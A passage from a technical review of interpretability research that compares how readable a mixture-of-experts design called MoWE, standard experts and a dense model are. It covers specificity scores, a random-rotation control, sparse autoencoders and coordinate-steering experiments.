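MoWE's coordinates have by far the highest specificity of the three models' own coordinates because their descriptions differ more from one another. Their raw score is slightly lower than that of the standard experts. For the standard experts, 56 percent of the strongest texts were code, so "code" described many coordinates fairly well. For MoWE, the share was 39 percent.

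Apart from the general weaknesses of automated descriptions, the score is limited because it covers only each coordinate's highest values, not its weak or negative ones. The scores also come from one trained model of each design and a single judge model, so the confidence intervals reflect variation between layers and coordinates but not between training runs or judges. The result for the standard experts is consistent with a smaller trial, in which they scored 0.193 in one layer, compared with 0.388 for a dense model.

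### The random-rotation control

A random rotation multiplies every output vector by the same orthogonal matrix. It preserves all lengths and angles, so no information is lost, but each new coordinate is a mixture of all 768 old ones. Comparing the two sets tests whether the old coordinates are more readable than random mixtures of them.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) noted in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that an ordinary transformer's output coordinates are special in practice, although in theory they should not be, because no activation function acts on them individually. The researchers provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the size of its updates separately for each dimension.

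The effect seems to be small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each residual-stream coordinate in one language model with the most correlated coordinate in another, then checked the match on new sentences. Across pairs drawn from 12 models, the average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation fell in every pair, so the original coordinates have some special status, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match gave a far better match than either the original or the randomly rotated coordinates.

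Rotation leaves the dense model's specificity unchanged and raises that of the standard experts slightly, within the margin of error. It lowers MoWE's specificity from 0.523 to 0.384, about the dense model's level, so MoWE's readability depends on its particular coordinates.

However, some of this advantage may follow directly from the design. In a standard layer, a token with an unusually large output vector can be among the strongest examples for hundreds of coordinates, which makes their descriptions similar. In MoWE, the same token can affect at most 38 coordinates. Rotating MoWE's output removes this limit because it spreads every token's output over all 768. De Varda and colleagues excluded certain tokens for a related reason, after finding that these tokens' huge activations inflated the results. One could scale all output vectors to the same length before choosing the strongest texts,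 to check whether large vectors explain part of the advantage.

MoWE's lead over its own rotation also depends on the correction for borrowed descriptions. On raw scores, the rotated coordinates do better than the originals, 0.633 against 0.601. Mankash and colleagues' explanation is that the rotated coordinates tend to respond to code, so broad descriptions fit them. That seems reasonable, but in their earlier 10-layer trial the originals had the higher raw score, 0.376 against 0.119. That trial allowed several examples from the same text, so the raw score may be quite sensitive to how the examples are chosen.

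### An autoencoder at the same site

Yang and colleagues took their SAE features from the residual stream and MoE-X's neurons from inside an MLP, so a difference in scores could reflect what the two locations contain rather than how readable their units are. Mankash and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each SAE to the same vector whose coordinates they had scored. Each SAE has 12,288 features, of which 38 are active at a time.

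The SAE raises specificity by 0.114 in the dense model and by 0.032 in MoWE. MoWE's own coordinates score 0.035 higher than the dense model's SAE features, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070. MoWE's coordinates without an SAE are therefore about as readable as much of the structure that an SAE finds in the dense model's output.

The measured benefit of an SAE depends on where it is trained. MoWE's own coordinates gain a little from an SAE trained at the same site, with a confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.062 for the gain. The same team also trained SAEs on the residual stream after each block, and their features scored 0.506 for the dense model and 0.523 for MoWE. Comparing MoWE's coordinates with these features instead would suggest no gain from an SAE.

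Only SAE features that fire often enough received a score, and on average 52 percent of the features were dead in the dense model and 70 percent in MoWE. Reconstruction was also easy for MoWE's SAE, because its input has at most 38 non-zero entries and it can use 38 features per input. It could reconstruct the vector exactly by giving each coordinate one feature for positive values and another for negative ones. Comparing the SAE's directions with the coordinate axes would show how many features just copy a coordinate in this way.

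There is no SAE for the standard expert model. Its output might contain features as specific as MoWE's that don't line up with the coordinates. The rotation control can't rule this out, because a random rotation is very unlikely to align the coordinates with those features.

### Changing the coordinates

MoWE completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Mankash and colleagues took the seven largest coordinate values from that prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and added them to "A rectangle has four". This changed the top prediction from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 matched random sets of coordinates had the same effect. They chose the prompts and the multiplier while constructing the example, so it is better treated as an illustration than a test.

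Another experiment includes the dense model. For each model, the researchers stored seven coordinate values from the start of a refusal and added them to 100 requests about building explosives, each followed by "I am". In all 100 cases, MoWE's most likely next word became one that could begin a refusal, while the dense model produced no new refusals. But MoWE's experts write only 722 coordinate values per token across the 19 layers, whereas the dense model writes 14,592. Seven values are a larger share of MoWE's output, so the test favours MoWE even if its coordinates have no clearer meanings than the dense model's. The test also covers only one word of the response.

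### Output coordinates and the MoE-X claim

The standard experts' poor score is compatible with Yang and colleagues' claim, because that claim is about hidden neurons. Each output coordinate in a standard expert layer is a weighted sum over all the active hidden neurons. In the chess version of MoE-X, about 166 neurons are active on a token. Even if each had a single meaning, an output coordinate could still mix all of their meanings.

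This also explains how the result can be consistent with *The Expert Strikes Back*, where a single hidden neuron in an ordinary expert often detected a concept nearly as well as a larger group did. Arora and colleagues found a similar contrast between output coordinates and hidden neurons in their circuits for a dense model.

MoWE's high score isn't evidence for MoE-X, because MoWE uses a learned router and a smooth activation function rather than sparsity-aware routing and ReLU experts. Its hidden neurons might not be interpretable at all. Each coordinate sums the contributions of eight neurons. Two of them could each respond to both prices and times of day, and the coordinate could still respond only to prices if their responses to times of day cancel.

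Mankash and colleagues have released the three final models, so anyone could apply the specificity score to their hidden neurons. Comparing MoWE with the standard expert model would be particularly fair, since each has 6,144 hidden neurons per layer and runs 304 of them on a token. If the standard experts' neurons scored well, routing would be producing readable hidden neurons whose meanings mix only when the layer adds their outputs. If they scored as poorly as the output coordinates, that would count against the idea that routing alone makes neurons readable and strengthen the case for additional constraints such as ReLU experts.
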